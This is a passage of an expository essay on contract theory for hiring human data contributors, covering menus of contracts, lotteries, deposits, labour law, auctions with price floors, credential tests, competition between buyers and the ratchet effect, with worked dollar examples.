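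The following numbers fit their conditions. An expert passes 90% of the time with care and 60% without it. Their time is valuable, so the hour costs them $45 with care and $30 without. A beginner passes 40% of the time with care and 10% without, at a cost of $22 or $12. The developer offers a choice between a $50 bonus for passing and a guaranteed $8 plus a $35 bonus for passing. The expert breaks even on the first offer by being careful, but would lose $5.50 on the second with care and $1 without. The beginner breaks even on the second offer by being careful and would lose at least $2 on the first.

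The cheapest single contract that keeps both people careful is a $50 bonus with $2 of base pay, which pays the expert $2 more than the work costs. The menu works perfectly here, saving that $2 per expert. In this example and all three in the supplement, the better type passes more often when careless than the other type does when careful. Contributors who differ that much would probably have different résumés too.

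### Finer grades give a menu more to work with

When results are pass-or-fail, a contract has one bonus, and every contributor prefers a larger one. With three or more grades, the developer can also choose which results to reward, and that choice can attract one type of contributor without attracting another.

Suppose a reviewer classes each answer as weak, strong on facts or strong on style, and one kind of specialist is good at facts and the other at style. For both, taking care costs $20. A careless answer is weak half of the time and falls in each of the other classes a quarter of the time. A careful answer shows the specialist's own strength half of the time and falls in each of the other classes a quarter of the time. The developer can offer a choice between a contract that pays $80 for a "facts" grade and one that pays $80 for a "style" grade. With an extra dollar to break ties, each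 specialist picks the contract for their own strength, takes care, and earns $40 on average. A single contract would have to pay $80 for either grade to get both kinds to take care, and each would then earn $60 on average. This is Gottlieb and Moreira's example of how their result fails, with dollar amounts added.

Finer grades can matter even when contributors differ only in what an hour of effort costs them. *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2021) has a running example that translates well to rubric writing. One hour of effort always produces a good rubric, three hours produce a good or an excellent one with equal probability, and ten hours always produce an excellent one. A good rubric is worth $100 and an excellent one $300. An hour costs half the contributors $10 and the other half $40.

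The best single contract pays $40 for a good rubric and $80 for an excellent one. Low-cost contributors work for three hours, high-cost contributors for one, and the developer makes $100 per contributor. It makes $110 from this menu:

- $140 for an excellent rubric, nothing for a good one
- $40 for a good rubric, nothing for an excellent one

Low-cost contributors take the first contract and work for ten hours, while high-cost contributors take the second and work for one hour. To get the same work from a single contract, the developer would have to pay $180 for an excellent rubric, because paying $40 for a good one makes stopping early more tempting.

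Refusing to pay for excellent work is a general way to separate contributors, though it looks perverse. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (Liu, 2025) studies contributors who can aim for any mixture of results through effort. The best option is either a single contract or a menu that excludes some of the best results from the contract for contributors who find the work harder, or some of the worst results from the contract for those who find it easier. A vendor could do something similar by offering separate contracts for routine and difficult rubrics.

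The same rubric example shows how hidden effort limits what a menu can achieve. When the developer could verify work, suitable payments could support any set of workloads that didn't rise with cost. Having everyone work three hours meets that condition, but no menu can achieve it when effort is hidden. Going from one hour to three costs a high-cost contributor another $80 and raises the chance of an excellent rubric by 50 percentage points, so the excellent rubric has to pay at least $160 more than the good one. Going from three hours to ten costs a low-cost contributor $70 for the same improvement, so the difference can be at most $140 if they are to stop at three. Offering two separate contracts doesn't solve this, because either the low-cost contributors would take the one with the larger difference and work ten hours, or the high-cost contributors would take the other and stop after one.

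### How large the gain can be

Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020), in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, asked how much more a principal could earn with a menu than with the best single contract. They found a case where the principal earned twice as much and left open whether the ratio could be larger. Three years later, Guruganesh and colleagues found that the ratio has no upper limit. With only three types of contributor, it can grow in proportion to the number of actions open to a contributor. With two actions, it can grow with the logarithm of the number of types.

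The constructions use results that have no value in themselves but reveal effort in some people. For example, long lists of references might be good evidence of care from chemists, while historians produce them without trying. A single contract that rewards references motivates the chemists but also pays historians who make no effort. With a menu, the developer can pay chemists for references and attract historians to a different contract that pays for something only they produce.

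*A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the ratio of a menu's earnings to a single contract's can grow in proportion to the number of actions, even when people differ only in cost per unit of effort. The example in the proof is far from any real workforce. To guarantee that a menu earns twice as much as a single contract, it uses 25 actions and 12 types of people, and each type's cost is 2¹²⁵⁰ times the previous one's, a number with 377 digits. The theorem therefore shows that one contract is not always nearly as good as a menu, but it gives no reason to expect a large gain from a menu when people's costs differ by a factor of two or ten. The rubric menu above gains 10%.

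### Offering a lottery over bonuses

A developer can get more out of a menu by making one of the offers random. Guruganesh and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of contributor, adapted here to finding stumpers, which are prompts that a model gets wrong. Each stumper is worth $1,000 to the developer. A specialist finds one 40% of the time with $360 of effort and never finds one without it. A generalist finds one 5% of the time without effort and 10% of the time with $25 of effort.

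With a single bonus, the developer makes at most $50 from each pair of contributors. It makes that amount whether it pays nothing and relies on the generalist's luck, pays $500 and motivates only the generalist, or pays $900 and motivates both.

Now suppose the developer offers a certain $500 bonus or a one-in-three chance of a $900 bonus, and tells people the result of the draw before they start work. The generalist gains $25 from the first offer and an average of $21.67 from the second, so takes the first. The specialist can't cover the cost of effort at $500 but breaks even at $900, so takes the lottery (adding a dollar to the $900 would break the tie). The developer makes $50 from the generalist and an average of $13.33 from the specialist, which raises its total by more than a quarter.

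The lottery turns away two thirds of the specialists even though their work would be worth more than it costs, much as the menu of workloads cut the high-cost contract. It separates the two types, even with a pass-or-fail result, because contributors choose their effort after the draw. This explains the apparent conflict with Gottlieb and Moreira, whose supplement extends the theorem to random payments. Their proof replaces each lottery with its average payment, which is valid if people choose their effort before the draw. A specialist facing an average bonus of $300 would do nothing, but one who already knows they have won the $900 will work.

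Lotteries add less when each contributor chooses only whether to work and produces nothing if they don't. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, in that case, the best single share of the value earns at least a fixed fraction of what the best menu of lotteries over shares earns, however many types of contributor there are.

### Finding the best menu, or settling for a share

The best menu is easy to calculate for a short list of types. With three types and four levels of effort, a developer can go through all 64 ways of assigning effort to types and solve a standard optimisation problem for each. With 20 types there are about a trillion assignments, and there is probably no shortcut. *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2022) proves that, in general, no fast method can get even within a fixed percentage of the best menu, with as few as four possible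 results, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P ≠ NP. The best menu can be found quickly when there are only two possible results or a handful of types. For menus of randomised contracts, a fast method can get as close to the best one as the developer likes.

Alon and colleagues found a fast method for handling contributors who differ only in cost, provided the number of effort levels is fixed. Castiglioni and colleagues then showed that this problem is as hard as the general one when the number of levels can grow.

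A linear contract is much simpler and can do well. Suppose costs are spread evenly from zero up to some maximum, so that virtual cost is exactly twice actual cost. A contributor who keeps half of the value they create compares half of that value with their cost. This leads to the same choice as comparing the full value with twice the cost, as the developer wants. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2022) confirms that a linear contract is optimal in this case, provided the contributors with the highest costs are too expensive to be worth employing.

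For other distributions, some linear contract is guaranteed to earn the developer at least a quarter of the total surplus (the value of the work minus what it costs contributors) if costs start at zero and higher costs are never more common than lower ones. If the lowest cost is above zero, the guarantee is one ninth, provided that contributors with up to three times the lowest cost account for no more than a third of the surplus. These are worst-case guarantees, measured against the total surplus, which even the best menu usually can't capture in full. Linear contracts do badly when the developer already knows almost exactly what effort costs, because a contract designed for that cost can then capture nearly all of the surplus.

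Even the best menu may need as many contracts as there are types of contributor, and a developer using one can earn less when its contributors' costs fall. But paying contributors a share of a rubric's value requires estimating that value in dollars, which developers can rarely do before they have trained a model on the rubric.

### Deposits

Much of the cost of hidden effort comes from the floor on pay. If contributors paid $25 before the hour began and received $50 for passing, a careful contributor's expected pay would fall from $45 to $20. High-cost contributors would break even instead of gaining $25, and low-cost contributors would gain $10 instead of $35.

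With suitable deposits, the developer gains by buying care from the low-cost group when that care is worth more than $10, and from everyone when it is worth more than $30. These thresholds are the two groups' virtual costs of care, so the developer does as well as it would if it could observe contributors' care but not their costs.

A deposit still doesn't make the menu of two bonuses work. To draw low-cost contributors from the $50 bonus, the $25 bonus would have to come with a deposit of $2.50 or less, and high-cost contributors would then take it, guess, and gain $10. Castiglioni and colleagues show that this failure is typical when people differ only in their cost of effort. If pay has no floor and the results are varied enough to distinguish every level of effort, one contract does as well as any menu. The developer can set payments to produce exactly the expected pay it wants for each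 level of effort, and contributors with different costs then choose different levels under the same contract.

Deposits can still separate people by whether they sign up. With a $26 bonus and a deposit of $13.20, a low-cost contributor gains 20 cents by being careful. Someone who plans to guess would lose 20 cents on average and so stays away, as does anyone for whom being careful costs $20.

The developer can get the same effect as a $25 deposit without collecting cash, by cutting the guaranteed rate from $30 to $5 an hour and leaving the $50 bonus in place. Withholding part of contributors' earnings until their work passes review works in a similar way. All three arrangements expose careful contributors to bad luck, because one careful hour in ten fails the check and costs the contributor $25. They also give the vendor a reason to fail good work, since the vendor keeps the money when work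 fails.

### Risk, workload and the choice of test

The developer can also separate contributors if they dislike risk. Suppose it offers a $25 bonus, and the high-cost group guesses and collects an average of $12.50. Those who prefer a certain $10 to an even chance of $25 will take a flat $10 instead, which saves the developer an average of $2.50 each. Low-cost contributors will keep the bonus if they value a 90% chance of $25 at more than $20, which is likely if they are about as cautious as the high-cost group. Gottlieb and Moreira say this is why their theorem has to assume that people don't mind risk. Removing the safer offer makes people work harder, but it also takes away insurance they would have paid for. In this example, however, the people who take the flat $10 reveal that they won't be careful, and a developer that knew this would probably prefer not to hire them.

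A developer can verify how many hours a contributor commits to, so a menu can include hours. They separate contributors by how much they value their time, which may have little to do with their cost of being careful. Suppose one offer is 10 hours with a $50 bonus for each hour passed. To persuade low-cost contributors to accept $25 bonuses, the developer has to offer at least 28 hours. At 28 hours, high-cost contributors can guess throughout and gain $350, compared with $250 from the 10-hour offer. The developer can therefore vary the hours on its menu, but it can't use longer hours to make up for a weaker incentive to be careful.

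Commitments also have to be enforceable. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025), in *Contractibility Design*, model a buyer that can fine a supplier only when it can prove a breach, and must pay to draft terms precise enough to prove one. The best menu then has a limited number of tiers, even if drafting is cheap. When two tiers are already close together, adding one halfway between them raises the buyer's profit by an amount that shrinks with the cube of the gap, while the added drafting cost shrinks only with its square. A vendor can prove that someone worked 12 hours instead of 30, but would struggle to prove that they broke a promise to read carefully.

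The developer can also put different tests on the menu. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) considers people who know more than the tester about whether their submission is good. Each contract has a pass threshold, a reward for passing and a stake the person pays to enter.

Suppose a lenient review approves 80% of good batches of rubrics and 10% of bad ones, and a strict review approves 50% and 2%. A confident contributor thinks there is a 20% chance that their batch is bad, while a doubtful one thinks the chance is 60%. Both reviews pay $100 for approval. The lenient review requires a stake of $40, and the strict one requires $20.

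| | Lenient review, $40 stake | Strict review, $20 stake |
|---|---|---|
| Confident contributor's expected gain | $26.00 | $20.40 |
| Doubtful contributor's expected gain | −$2.00 | $1.20 |

Each contributor chooses the review that suits the developer, which can be lenient with batches that are probably good. If both stakes were $20, everyone would want the lenient review.

Shi and colleagues describe every menu that separates people in this way. Under any one contract, a person's expected gain falls linearly as the chance of a bad submission rises. A menu separates types if each type expects to gain most from its own contract, so that the best available gain is a convex function of that chance. The tester can then do as well statistically as if it knew everyone's private beliefs. The extra cost compared with a single contract can be made arbitrarily small, but contributors then gain almost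 nothing by choosing correctly and may not bother to work out which contract suits them.

The quality of each submission is already fixed in this model, so nobody can improve it by taking more care. A menu of tests could help a vendor decide how closely to review finished work, but on this evidence it would not motivate anyone to do the work properly. The paper's only numerical tests are simulations.

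### What the law allows

Employment law restricts both deposits and binding workloads. As Gottlieb and Moreira observe, a minimum wage imposes limited liability on an employment contract. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act lets an employer pay by the piece or add bonuses, as long as earnings for the week reach the minimum. Its regulations require employers to pay that minimum "free and clear", so a deposit or a deduction for failed work can't reduce pay below it. An employer has room to move guaranteed pay into a bonus only if its hourly rate is well above the minimum.

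The Act's minimum wage doesn't cover independent contractors, which is how vendors classify most contributors. A contract can therefore pay them nothing unless their work passes review. But if the plaintiffs in the class actions against Mercor establish that its contributors are employees, the minimum would apply to the hours they worked. Asking applicants for an up-front payment may also put off careful ones, because the US Federal Trade Commission warns job seekers that such requests are a sign of a scam.

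Holding people to a workload is harder still. Courts in common-law countries generally won't order someone to carry out personal services, and they may refuse to enforce a fixed charge for leaving if it amounts to a penalty instead of a reasonable estimate of the loss. A vendor can avoid these problems by paying a completion bonus, but this raises pay for those who stay. US courts also consider how much control a vendor has over when and how much people work when they decide whether a contractor is really an employee. A vendor that enforced a 30-hour week would therefore strengthen its contributors' claim to a minimum wage, which would reinforce the floor on pay that makes menus fail.

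## When low-cost contributors do worse work, and when skilled ones have better offers elsewhere

In most of the examples so far, contributors who took care did equally good work, so the developer wanted as much work as possible from those with the lowest costs. But a contributor may have low costs because nobody else will pay much for their time, or because they do the task badly.

Suppose half of the contributors have a cost of $10 and produce work worth $12, while the other half have a cost of $20 and produce work worth $40. Each person can do one task, and the developer can't judge the quality of the work until long after it has paid. If the developer knew each contributor's type, it would pay each one exactly their cost and make $2 on each low-cost contributor and $20 on each high-cost one, or $11 on average.

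Without that knowledge, the developer has to offer $20 to get the high-cost contributors, and the low-cost contributors accept it too. The average piece of work is worth $26, so the developer makes $6 per person. If it offered $10, it would get only the poorer work and make $1 per person.

### Why a menu can't pick out the better workers

No pair of payments can keep low-cost contributors away while attracting high-cost ones, because a low-cost person always gains more from doing the task than a high-cost person does. Suppose the developer offers $20 for the task or $10 for doing nothing, hoping that low-cost contributors will take the $10. High-cost contributors only break even on the task, so they would take the $10 too. Raising the payment for the task to $30 would win them back, but low-cost contributors would then gain $20 by doing the task, so they would also return.

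This is the earlier rule that workloads can't rise with cost. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2025) gives a version for several people who want the same job. Payments can make everyone report their cost honestly only if a higher cost never improves a person's chance of getting the job. The rule did little harm when the developer wanted to give low-cost people more work anyway. Here the developer wants to give them less, so the best it can do under this rule is make everyone a single offer of $20.

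Contributors may know how good their work is as well as what it costs them. *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2022) shows that a buyer who can't verify quality gains nothing by asking about it. Two people with the same cost rank every offer in the same order, even if their work differs in quality, so their choices can't reveal who is better. A menu sorts people by cost, and the developer learns about quality only to the extent that cost predicts it.

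Sometimes the developer ends up with only the poor work. If the high-cost contributors' work were worth $25, the average contributor's work would be worth $18.50, and hiring everyone at $20 would lose $1.50 per person. The developer would do better to offer $10, which only the low-cost contributors would accept. Offering $10 is the better choice whenever the high-cost contributors' work is worth less than $30, even though that work costs only $20 to produce.

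### When an auction is the wrong way to buy

An auction makes the problem worse because it selects the person with the lowest cost. Suppose two people from this population bid for one job, and the winner receives the other person's bid. Half of the time, one bidder is low-cost and the other high-cost. The low-cost bidder wins, receives $20 and produces work worth $12. Including the cases where both bidders have the same cost, the developer makes $1.50 on average. It would make $6 on average by picking one of them at random and paying $20. A second bidder raised the developer's profit when everyone did equally good work, but here it lowers it by $4.50.

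In *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, Manelli and Vincent (1995) worked out when auctions are best and when sequential offers are best if suppliers privately know their quality. They found that auctions are frequently inefficient for procurement. Often the buyer should instead put the possible suppliers in some order and make each a take-it-or-leave-it offer until one accepts.

The choice depends on how the value of the work, minus its virtual cost, changes as the contributor's cost rises. An auction with a price ceiling is best if this difference falls throughout, and random choice is best if it rises throughout. When costs are evenly spread, virtual cost rises by $2 for each extra dollar of actual cost, so random choice is best only if each extra dollar of cost adds more than $2 of value.

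Lopomo and colleagues solved a case in between, where the difference rises up to some cost and then falls. They assume one job and several bidders who look alike to the buyer. Under these assumptions, no scheme does better than an auction with a floor price as well as a ceiling, whether the buyer cares about its own profit, the total benefit to everyone or a mixture of the two. Everyone whose cost is below the floor bids exactly the floor, and the buyer draws lots among them. If only one person bids the floor, that person wins and receives the second-lowest bid.

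In their worked example, converted to dollars, two people each have a cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100. A rubric is worth $87.50 if its writer has a cost of $25, $150 at a cost of $50 and $200 at a cost of $100, so quality rises with cost, and rises fastest at the low end. The best price floor is $75. People with costs of $30 and $60 would both bid $75 and have an even chance of getting the job at that price. If their costs were $30 and $90, the person with the $30 cost would win and receive $90. With this floor, the buyer makes $36.85 on average, compared with $33.33 from either an ordinary auction or choosing one of the two at random and paying $100.

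The floor becomes more valuable as more people bid. With ten bidders, the lowest cost is usually very low, and by the example's formulas the buyer would earn only about $15 in an ordinary auction, compared with $37.50 with the floor. In general, the best floor doesn't depend on the number of bidders, and extra bidders help a buyer who has set it correctly.

Some public buyers instead throw out the lowest and highest bids. If everyone bids the same high price, the buyer will discard any bid that undercuts it, so competition can stop altogether. With a price floor, low-cost contributors can still win, but they can't improve their chances by bidding below the floor.

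Zhang extends the method to cases where quality rises sharply at some point above the lowest costs. The best auction then bans bids in certain ranges. In one example with costs from $0 to $100, people may bid either up to $34.60 or exactly $100. A winner whose only rival bid $100 receives $67.30, because a larger payment would tempt people with costs of $50 or $60 to bid low and avoid a tie. This auction earns about 8% more than an ordinary one, but a vendor might struggle to explain it to contributors.

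Evidence that low bids can bring worse work comes from public contracts. Lopomo and colleagues cite Francesco Decarolis's finding that delays and cost overruns tended to be lower when a method picked winners almost at random than when the lowest bidder won. They also estimate that a floor on bids would have brought the Italian government "nontrivial" savings, though this depends on their assumptions about how much the government values quality.

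The same pattern could easily arise in human data work. A contributor who plans to paste every task into a chatbot has very low costs and can undercut anyone who reads the material. Lopomo and colleagues sketch a similar model in which suppliers choose their quality after winning, and those with the lowest overall costs choose the lowest quality.

### Tests, credentials and unpaid trials

Since a developer can't use prices to select the better workers, it may add other requirements, such as a degree, an interview, a qualification test or an unpaid assessment. These help if they deter people who would do worse work. The table applies two invented requirements to the contributors from the start of the section.

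| Requirement | Burden on low-cost group | Burden on high-cost group | Pay needed to attract high-cost group | Who applies | Profit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $20 | everyone | $6.00 |
| Subject exam | $12 | $1 | $21 | high-cost only | $9.50 |
| Unpaid trial | $5 | $10 | $30 | everyone | −$4.00 |

The exam works because people who do worse work would have to study for it and would lose $1 by applying. The trial takes everyone the same time, which is a heavier burden on people whose time is more valuable. The developer has to pay more to keep those people, and the higher pay makes the job even more attractive to everyone else.

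Yang (2025), in *Costly Multidimensional Screening*, gives general conditions under which a buyer should rely on work and pay alone, without any such hurdle:

- The hurdle is wasteful, meaning that it costs more than anything useful it produces.
- There is one buyer, and everyone who refuses its offers is left equally well off.
- People who find the work less costly also tend to find the hurdle less costly.
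- If more work from one person is worth its cost, so is more work from anyone with a lower cost.

The buyer's main difficulty is that low-cost people take offers designed for high-cost people, and a hurdle that low-cost people clear more easily won't stop them. The exam in the table helps because it breaks the third condition. Yang's example is an insurer whose high-risk customers value cover at $3 and cost $2.50 to serve, while low-risk customers value it at $2 and cost nothing. Selling to everyone at $2 earns 75 cents per person. Requiring customers to climb stairs, which only the high-risk ones find hard, drives those customers away and raises earnings to $1. Making customers wait in line doesn't help if high-risk people have more free time.

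The last condition matters when some work is worth less than it costs the contributor to do. Suppose the low-cost group's work is worth only $8, so hiring everyone at $20 earns the developer $4 per person. Suppose also that a pointless wait costs low-cost people nothing and high-cost people $10, and that the developer offers $20 for the task or $10 for waiting. Low-cost people gain $10 either way, so an extra cent for waiting persuades them to wait, while an extra cent for the task persuades high-cost people to work. The developer then earns almost $5 per person, more than by hiring everyone. If the low-cost group's work is worth $12, as before, hiring everyone earns $6 per person and the paid wait earns less, consistent with Yang's theorem.

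Yang also applies the theorem to hiring. If more able people find both the job and a credential easier, a firm with no competitors doesn't need the credential, because it can offer a wage too low for less able people to accept. This approach works when the best workers also have the lowest costs, which is the reverse of the $12 and $40 example.

### When a test is worth its cost

The theorem covers hurdles from which the developer learns only who is willing to face them. A test score can also be direct evidence of skill. Suppose a free test passes 80% of the high-cost group and 30% of the low-cost group, and the developer pays $20 to those who pass. The developer then makes $6.80 per applicant, 80 cents more than without the test, before paying anyone to write or grade it.

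The advantage disappears if the test takes unpaid time worth $4 to each applicant. High-cost contributors have an 80% chance of passing, so the developer has to raise pay by $5 to make applying worthwhile. Low-cost contributors still apply, because a 30% chance of gaining $15 is worth $4.50. The developer now makes only $4.05 per applicant.

If it wants to hire as many people as possible, it should drop the test. If it has more applicants than jobs, profit per job matters more, and that is $7.36 with the test and $6 without. A long project also spreads the $4 over many tasks, but contributors may hesitate to invest in a test for a project that can end at any time.

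A paid trial on real tasks avoids some of this waste because the developer can use the results. It still attracts people who want only the trial payment, so the rate should be low enough that doing the trial badly isn't worth their time.

Past ratings can be a poor guide to the work in question, as the suspected chatbot use among highly rated Mechanical Turk workers showed. Chatbots can also stop a test from working. If they cut the low-cost group's burden in the exam example from $12 to $2, its members will apply for the $21 job and gain $9 each. The developer's profit falls from $9.50 to $5, which is less than it would make without the exam. A vendor that hires only people who pass a test can't see how the others would have done. To check whether the test still predicts good work, it could admit a few people who fail and compare their later work with that of people who pass.

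### When fast workers have better offers elsewhere

Good contributors may be expensive because other employers want them. An outside option is what someone would gain by refusing the developer's offers. Basic screening models assume it is the same for everyone, but Martimort and Stole (2022), in *Participation constraints in discontinuous adverse selection models*, list competition from other buyers among the reasons to drop that assumption.

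In the earlier example, the developer's best menu was 50 tasks for $800 or 30 tasks for $600. Contributors with a cost of $10 per task are fast, and those with a cost of $20 are slow. In this version, fast contributors could gain some amount elsewhere, after subtracting the cost of that work, while slow contributors have no other offers. Rent now means what a contributor gains beyond their outside option.

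| Fast person's outside option | Offer for fast people | Offer for slow people | Fast person's rent | Slow person's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50 tasks for $800 | 30 tasks for $600 | $300 | $0 |
| $350 | 50 tasks for $850 | 35 tasks for $700 | $0 | $0 |
| $450 | 50 tasks for $950 | 40 tasks for $800 | $0 | $0 |
| $550 | 55 tasks for $1,100 | 40 tasks for $800 | $0 | $0 |
| $700 | 60 tasks for $1,300 | 40 tasks for $900 | $0 | $100 |

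When fast people's outside offer is worth $350, the developer has to pay them more than the original menu did. It then has less need to make the smaller contract unattractive to them, so it raises that contract from 30 tasks to 35. At $450, both workloads are what a fully informed developer would choose. Not knowing people's costs no longer hurts the developer, because the pay that keeps fast people from leaving also keeps them from taking the smaller contract.

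At $700, the usual pattern reverses. Fast people must receive so much that slow people want to pass themselves off as fast. If the larger contract were 50 tasks for $1,200, a slow person would gain $200 by taking it, and the developer would have to offer the same gain on the smaller contract. Asking for 60 tasks on the larger contract halves the slow people's rent. The extra ten tasks cost a fast person $100 and are worth only $50 to the developer, who accepts that waste to save $100 on each slow person. Fast people get more work than is efficient and earn no rent, while slow people each earn $100 in rent.

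Economists call these opposing temptations countervailing incentives. Aguirre and Beitia (2014), in *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models*, define them as arising when a person's type determines whether they would gain by overstating or understating it. When fast people have no outside option, they want to look slow, because slow people get more per task. If fast people have much better offers elsewhere, the developer has to compensate them for turning those jobs down, so slow people want to look fast.

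*Countervailing incentives in agency problems* (Lewis and Sappington, 1989) studies a regulated firm whose cost per unit is low when its fixed cost is high. A contributor's outside option works like a fixed cost, since a fast person gives it up whether they do one task or 60. As Aguirre and Beitia describe the result, a firm in the middle of the cost range makes no profit, and a group of firms around it receive the same contract. *Participation constraints in adverse selection models* (Jullien, 2000) extends the analysis and finds that middle types may earn no rent or get no contract.

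Slow contributors may therefore earn a rent even when the developer has set their rate carefully, because the rent keeps them from claiming a speciality that commands much higher pay. If the developer can verify that speciality cheaply, it can offer the $1,200 contract only to real specialists and pay everyone else no more than the work costs them.

### When contributors take two menus at once

So far, we have assumed that a contributor who takes one job gives up another. A contributor may also work for several platforms in the same week, without any of them knowing about the others.

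Suppose two developers both offer the original menu, and a contributor can do up to 60 tasks a week. A fast contributor could gain $300 by taking 50 tasks from one developer, or $600 by taking 30 tasks from each. Fast contributors therefore choose the contract meant for slow contributors at both developers, and neither developer can tell them from slow ones. Each developer makes $750 from a fast contributor instead of $950.

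Bernheim and Whinston (1986) call it common agency when one person's action affects several parties, who typically want different things from that person. In that situation, a developer designing a menu needs to know what else contributors are being offered. The developer could ask for exclusivity, but this would be hard to enforce and would fit poorly with treating contributors as independent contractors.

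### Competing for the best people

Even when each contributor works for only one buyer at a time, competition between buyers changes which contracts remain profitable. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed this for insurance in 1976. If insurers sell everyone the same policy, a rival can attract only the low-risk customers by offering less cover at a lower price. The insurers still selling the original policy are left with the high-risk customers and lose money.

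Human data buyers could attract fast workers in a similar way. Suppose half of contributors are fast and write 20 rubrics a week, while the other half are slow and write 10. Each rubric is worth $50. Everyone also checks their sources, but the developer can't measure this checking. If pay rises above $20 per rubric, contributors stop checking, and the developer loses $100 of value per person. Competition drives profits to zero.

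A buyer offering a salary of $450 plus $20 per rubric would break even if everyone accepted. Fast people would earn $850 and slow people $650. But a rival could offer a salary of $90 plus $40 per rubric. Fast people would leave to earn $890, while slow people would stay because the rival's contract would pay them only $490. The rival would make $10 on each fast person even after losing the value of the checks, and the original buyer would lose $150 on each slow person.

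Further competition leads to two contracts. Slow people get a $300 salary plus $20 per rubric, or $500 in total, while fast people get a $100 salary plus $40 per rubric, or $900 in total. If fast people's rate per rubric were any lower, their contract would need a larger salary to match the value of their work, and slow people would switch to it. Buyers therefore pay heavily for output they can count and lose $100 worth of careful checking from every fast person.

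*Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2015) analyses this trade-off in general. A single buyer offers the most talented workers the right bonus but offers less talented workers too small a bonus, to reduce the rent it must pay the talented. Under strong competition, less talented workers get the right bonus and talented workers get one that is too large. As competition increases from zero, total welfare first rises and then falls. Both groups earn at least as much as before, but the gap between them widens. If less talented workers are scarce enough, no set of competing offers is stable, much as in Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurance market.

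The harm arises because workers neglect work that nobody measures. If measured output were all that mattered, strong competition would lead to the right bonuses. Bénabou and Tirole's empirical evidence mainly concerns executives and other performance-paid workers, so it doesn't show that data vendors' bonuses are already too large. But a vendor that recruits experts with large bonuses for finished rubrics would face the same problem if careful checking slowed the experts down.

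A limit on bonuses could help. If no buyer could pay more than $20 per rubric, the shared contract would survive and average earnings would rise from $700 to $750 a week, with fast people losing $50 and slow people gaining $150. But buyers might compete through other rewards that cost more than they are worth to workers. Bénabou and Tirole show that a cap can then make some buyers or workers worse off than having no cap, and none better off.

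Competition can also make credentials useful again. If a certificate costs a fast person $90 and a slow person $310, buyers could offer certificate holders a salary of $600 plus $20 per rubric. Fast people would keep $910 after paying for the certificate, compared with $900 under the large bonus. Slow people would keep only $490, so they would prefer their own $500 contract. Yang likewise finds that competing firms may require costly credentials even when abler people obtain them more easily. Competition raises what abler people can earn elsewhere, and employers then have to keep less able people from taking the offers meant for abler ones.

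## What happens when the developer learns from contributors' choices and changes the terms

So far, the developer has offered its menu only once. But many projects last longer than a week, and a contributor who picks 50 tasks for $800 reveals that each task costs them $10. The following week, the developer can offer the same person 50 tasks for $500. A contributor who expects this will choose the 30-task contract instead, so that the developer thinks their costs are high.

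Economists call this the ratchet effect: people hold back because they expect good results to bring lower pay or higher targets. Factory workers understood this long before there was a theory, as shown by interviews that Stanley Mathewson published in 1931 and that Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010) quote in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*. When piece-rate workers in one tyre plant raised their earnings to $12 a day, the company immediately cut the rate, and after that they took care not to earn more than $7. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning.

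### The $10 and $20 contributors over two weeks

Suppose a project lasts two weeks, with the same contributors and the same value of work each week. A developer that could commit to keeping the original menu would make $850 per contributor each week, or $1,700 over the two weeks.

If the developer sets new terms after the first week, it will offer low-cost contributors who have revealed their costs $500 for 50 tasks, which leaves them no gain. It will offer low-cost contributors who have passed for high-cost $800 for 40 tasks, which leaves them a gain of $400. In the first week, the original menu gives low-cost contributors the same $300 gain from either contract, so they all choose the 30 tasks to get the $400 later.

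To get low-cost contributors to reveal that their costs are low, the developer has to add $400 to the larger contract in the first week, raising it to $1,200 for 50 tasks. High-cost contributors would then want it too, because they would gain $200 from the 50 tasks and could refuse the second week's offer. The developer can prevent this only by widening the gap between the two workloads. Each extra task costs a high-cost contributor $10 more than it costs a low-cost one, so a $400 premium requires a gap of at least 40 tasks.

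The best menu with that gap is 60 tasks for $1,200 or 20 tasks for $400. Both types are indifferent, but adding a 61st task for $15 breaks both ties. There is no longer a quantity discount, because both contracts pay $20 a task. The smaller workload is half of what a fully informed developer would choose.

| First-week offer | What happens | Week 1 profit | Week 2 profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
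| Original menu, terms kept | types separate | $850 | $850 | $1,700 |
| Original menu, surprise change | types separate | $850 | $1,025 | $1,875 |
| Original menu, expected change | everyone takes 30 tasks | $750 | $850 | $1,600 |
| 60 tasks for $1,200 or 20 for $400 | types separate | $600 | $1,025 | $1,625 |
| 40 tasks for $800 | everyone takes it | $800 | $850 | $1,650 |

Once contributors expect the developer to change the terms, it makes more profit with a single offer, from which it learns nothing about them, than with a menu that separates them. Changing the terms on contributors who trust them is the most profitable option in the table, but only until contributors learn to expect it. After that, the developer makes $50 less per contributor than it would if it couldn't change the terms.

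Separation is still worthwhile if the second period is short enough. Let the second period be d times as long as the first. When d is at least a half, the separating menu earns 200d² dollars less than the single offer in the first period and 175d dollars more in the second, so separation stops being worthwhile when d reaches 7/8.

### Why the problem gets worse with many cost levels

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, modeled a central planner and a firm that is either productive or unproductive. The planner pays a lump sum plus a bonus for each unit of output, and revises both after the first period. A productive firm compares the bonus it would lose now by holding back with the profit it would gain later. Depending on how these compare, productive firms all hide their productivity, all reveal it, or choose at random.

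If a larger bonus makes hiding more expensive, the planner's best first-period bonus is at least as large as the one it would choose for a single period. A developer would then start with a rate for extra output at least as high as it would offer on a one-off job.

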